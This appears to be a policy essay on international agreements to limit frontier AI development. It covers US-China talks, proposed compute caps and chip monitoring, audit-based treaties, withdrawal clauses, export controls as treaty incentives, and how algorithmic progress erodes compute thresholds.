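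After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Its scope is also unclear. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he refers in one sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions". The first wording would bar a drone from choosing even one target by itself, while the second might allow it if a person had launched the operation. HotNews.ro's *Mesajul lui Xi după întâlnirea cu Trump* quotes the Chinese account of the meeting, in which Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control at all times.

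On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ reports that he did not say what they would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

| Instrument | Participants | Legal force | Effect on frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | States that ratify it | Binding | General duties, with exemptions for security, defence and research |
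| EU AI Act, 2024 | The EU and companies that sell there | Binding | Testing and reporting above 10²⁵ FLOP, but no cap |
| Summit declarations, 2023–2025 | Different states each time | Voluntary | None |
| UN Global Dialogue, 2025 | UN members | Voluntary | None |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Two states | No published legal duty | Warnings after an incident |
| Understanding on military decisions, November 2026 | Two states | Unwritten | None on development, only on military use |
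| White House Accord, September 2026 | One government and six companies | Voluntary | Internal controls and outside auditors |

### What governments say they want

The United States wants to avoid accidents without limiting its own progress. VOA reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, days before he announced the joint guardrails. The two statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by international bodies but would accept a deal with Xi. Bessent has said American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

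Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States has no incentive to limit its companies by treaty, because it can regulate them at home. This is true of dangers from American models, but American law cannot restrain a Chinese developer, so the argument becomes weaker as Chinese models improve.

China says the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI. Its foreign ministry also called its AI dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China gives up little by supporting a UN role while the UN has no power to inspect its laboratories. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. China's response to a concrete inspection plan would therefore show more about its willingness to accept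 binding rules than its support for the UN does.

The EU has gone further than either country in law, but Wilkinson and colleagues say its priorities have shifted from safety towards competitiveness, partly because of industry pressure and fear of an American reaction. Britain's government promised AI regulation and then focused on attracting American investment.

Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for AI and ask mainly for access to chips, data and computing power, which fits Rabitz's theory. They would probably have more reason to join a treaty that offered them that access than one that only restricted them.

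### A limit on training

The strictest of the recent proposals comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organization that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban any training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and smaller training runs would be unrestricted. The ban would cover models smaller than many already in use. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum to train.

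Scher and colleagues accept that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they choose a low legal limit. In the threshold experiments, however, pledges alone did not hold when the danger point was unknown, so the treaty would depend more on inspections and penalties than on the exact limit.

To enforce the limit, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to the data centres that use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A simple calculation shows why the number is so low. If one H100 carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and many chips work together without loss, a secret project would need the following times:

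| Hidden H100s | To reach 10²² FLOP | To reach 10²⁴ FLOP | To reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 198 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | 12 days |

A thousand chips, 0.006 per cent of the roughly 16 million in use at the end of 2025, could exceed the proposed limit in 12 days. They would need three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold above which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report their training. Inspectors could therefore miss a small hoard and still prevent the largest projects. Missing 100,000 chips would be much worse, and smugglers may have taken more than that to China in 2024.

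The proposal would also restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers build more capable models with the permitted computing power. Governments would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find violations. The research restrictions would probably be the hardest part to enforce, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its electricity use, but a few people can develop a better algorithm in secret. They would need some chips to test it, so the limits on hardware might slow them down, though nobody knows by how much.

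Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would lose its lead under the agreement, that inspections could expose secrets and that governments do not yet have the political will. They think all this is worth accepting to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction. A government that considers the danger remote, or doubts that its rivals would comply, will reach a different conclusion.

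They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that an agreement between the United States and China might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere reached the frontier. Two states would therefore be enough to start, but they would soon need others to join.

### Audits that decide whether development continues

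Scholefield, Martin and Barten would let developers of models above a threshold of computing power continue if they passed an audit. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft and its risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk was unacceptable. The threshold would only determine which models are audited, so it would not have to mark the point at which models become dangerous.

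The proposed treaties that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set their first threshold between 10²¹ FLOP, in a proposal by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, and 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher, in one by the campaign group PauseAI. Some add a second threshold above which only a joint international laboratory could develop models. These thresholds would need frequent revision as algorithms improve, and one pair of researchers suggests doing this every couple of months. Even the quickest adjustments under the Montreal Protocol normally took six months to bind the parties. An AI treaty might therefore have to let a technical body change the threshold without waiting for a conference of governments, which states may be reluctant to allow.

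The larger problem is that auditors have no test that can show a model is safe. The UK AI Security Institute has said that its own evaluations cannot certify safety. Small changes in the wording of a question can alter a model's score, and nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm.

The treaty's strictness would therefore depend on whether developers had to prove safety or the institutes had to prove danger. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Perhaps no developer could do so with today's tests, in which case the conditional treaty would become a ban. If the institutes had to prove danger, they might seldom have enough evidence to order a pause, and the treaty would be little more than a reporting requirement.

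The researcher Luca Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade policymakers that a model was dangerous. His example is a randomized trial of whether AI helps non-experts make a biological weapon. The 2025 trial with novices was similar, but too small to settle the question. A trial large enough to be convincing might take longer than the time between model releases.

### How a limit would end

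Governments may hesitate to accept a limit if they do not know when they can leave it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) looked at how earlier treaties dealt with this, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None set criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose, and most only explained how a single state could withdraw.

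Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four standards: whether they track the real danger, whether states can agree that they have been met, whether they leave states enough freedom, and whether they have worked before. These standards can conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the danger may be no smaller by then. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might reject its judgment because they weigh unemployment, war and extinction differently.

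He recommends combining them. The limit would apply for a fixed period, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for safe development. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If an outsider obtained enough chips and started building, the members would be free of the limit by the time its data centre opened.

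A short notice period for withdrawal makes the agreement easier to join but less reassuring. In a coordination game, each state needs confidence that the others will hold back, and it will have less if they can leave within four months. Finke acknowledges that companies expecting the limit to expire could also use the fixed period to buy chips and prepare for a race.

Finke assumes that only the fear of losing its reputation would keep a great power in the agreement. Other researchers have proposed giving governments digital keys to one another's AI data centres, so that any of them could stop the others' work by withholding its key. This would be a much stronger safeguard against cheating than reputation, but it would also let a rival shut down systems that a country's economy or army depended on. Governments might therefore see the keys as a greater threat than cheating.

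### Drafts prepared for a crisis

In their Chatham House paper, Wilkinson and colleagues focus more on when to propose a treaty than on what it should contain. They consider binding coordination on frontier AI close to impossible at present, but expect that a crisis could change this by forcing governments to decide quickly and making vetoes harder to defend. They therefore recommend writing treaties in advance, in separate parts that governments could adopt as needed, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They also propose giving AI safety institutes formal powers to act in an emergency and having engineers prepare ways to shut down a dangerous model.

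Past crises suggest that preparation matters. After the WannaCry cyberattacks of 2017, governments strengthened national agencies that already existed, while the response to Covid-19 was disjointed. The Vienna Convention, which governments signed before they learned of the ozone hole, also gives this view some support.

But a crisis may lead to rules that address only its most visible cause. The first conventions after Chernobyl did little to prevent another accident. The incidents of July 2026 have so far been followed by an incident channel and a voluntary accord. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that these incidents were too small, but they could say the same of any crisis that doesn't produce a treaty, so their prediction is hard to test.

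In a serious crisis, governments might also blame each other. Bessent already says that attackers are using dangerous Chinese models. If an AI system shut down a power grid and each side suspected the other, a working incident channel might be more useful than a draft treaty. The worst loss of control might leave no opportunity to negotiate afterwards. Preparing drafts takes little effort and is useful in any case, but waiting for a crisis makes sense only if governments can recover from the first large one.

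### Could chips do the work of Montreal's trade limits?

Members of an AI treaty could withhold advanced chips from outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members restricted trade with countries that had not joined. Whether this would work depends on who could buy the chips.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country could earn 10 by training AI freely on imported chips, but only 4 with its own, weaker chips. Under a treaty's limits, it would earn 6 with imported chips or 2 with its own, and inspections would cost it 1.

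| Who can buy the advanced chips | Country stays out | Country joins |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10 | 5 |
| Not this country, whatever it does | 4 | 1 |
| Only members of the treaty | 4 | 5 |

The country should join only in the last case. American controls on sales to China are closest to the second case, because they do not depend on whether China limits its AI development. The Straits Times reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them again and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. These controls may slow Chinese developers, but they give China no reason to accept a treaty. The Montreal Protocol's import bans, by contrast, did not apply to countries that complied.

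To create the same incentive, the United States would have to offer China its best chips in return for accepting limits and inspections. KJZZ reports that Trump instead wants to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none.

A few suppliers could run such a system at first. Besides the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands, it would probably need South Korea and Japan, whose companies make memory chips and manufacturing equipment. Countries that host data centres would have to prevent outsiders from renting chips there. China would eventually have to join as a supplier as well as a customer, because it could otherwise sell its own chips to countries that refused the limits.

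The threat to withhold chips would also weaken over time. If the country in the example improved its own chips enough to earn 7 with them instead of 4, it would do better to stay out than to join and earn 5. Trump has said that if the United States does not sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind, and said China was ordering few of the H200s it could buy from Nvidia because it wanted to develop its own. If he is right, the threat may still work for some years, but using it now gives China a stronger reason to develop its own chips.

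Chips also last longer than CFCs, which leaked out of equipment and left countries short soon after imports stopped. A country that can no longer import chips can keep using the ones it has for years. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin by locating existing chips and would not rely on export controls alone.

### When less computing power is enough

A tonne of CFC-11 destroyed as much ozone in 1998 as in 1987, so governments could limit the damage by limiting the tonnes. Computing power is a less stable measure. As algorithms and training data improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a fixed limit permits more dangerous models over time. Scher et al. and Finke both accept this. Finke adds that a cap would not stop progress even if set below the amount developers commonly use.

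Suppose that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. A model that needs C today will fit under a limit of L after

t = ln(C/L)/ln r

years. For a model that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today and a limit of 10²⁴, the results are:

| Computing power needed each year | Years until the model fits under the limit | Chips that can do in three years what 16 do today |
|---|---|---|
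| Falls by half | 6.6 | 2 |
| Falls by two-thirds | 4.2 | Less than 1 |
| Falls by nine-tenths | 2.0 | Less than 1 |

The parties could lower the limit every year to keep up, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, as the last column shows, until someone could break the rules with a single powerful computer. Inspecting a few hundred large data centres may be feasible, but inspecting every university and office would be far more expensive and would give governments an unwelcome power to watch their citizens.

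A simple limit on computing power would also miss what developers use after a model's initial training, either to improve the model or to run it for longer on each answer. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a threshold should count this later use. Leaving it out would let a developer stop the initial training just below the limit and use more computing power afterwards, but counting it would require inspectors to monitor a model for as long as anyone used it.

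Controlling chips could therefore enforce a limit for a few years, but probably not for decades unless research also slowed. At the table's middle rate, governments would have about four years to find a safe way to build the more capable models, or a way to restrict them that did not depend on counting chips.
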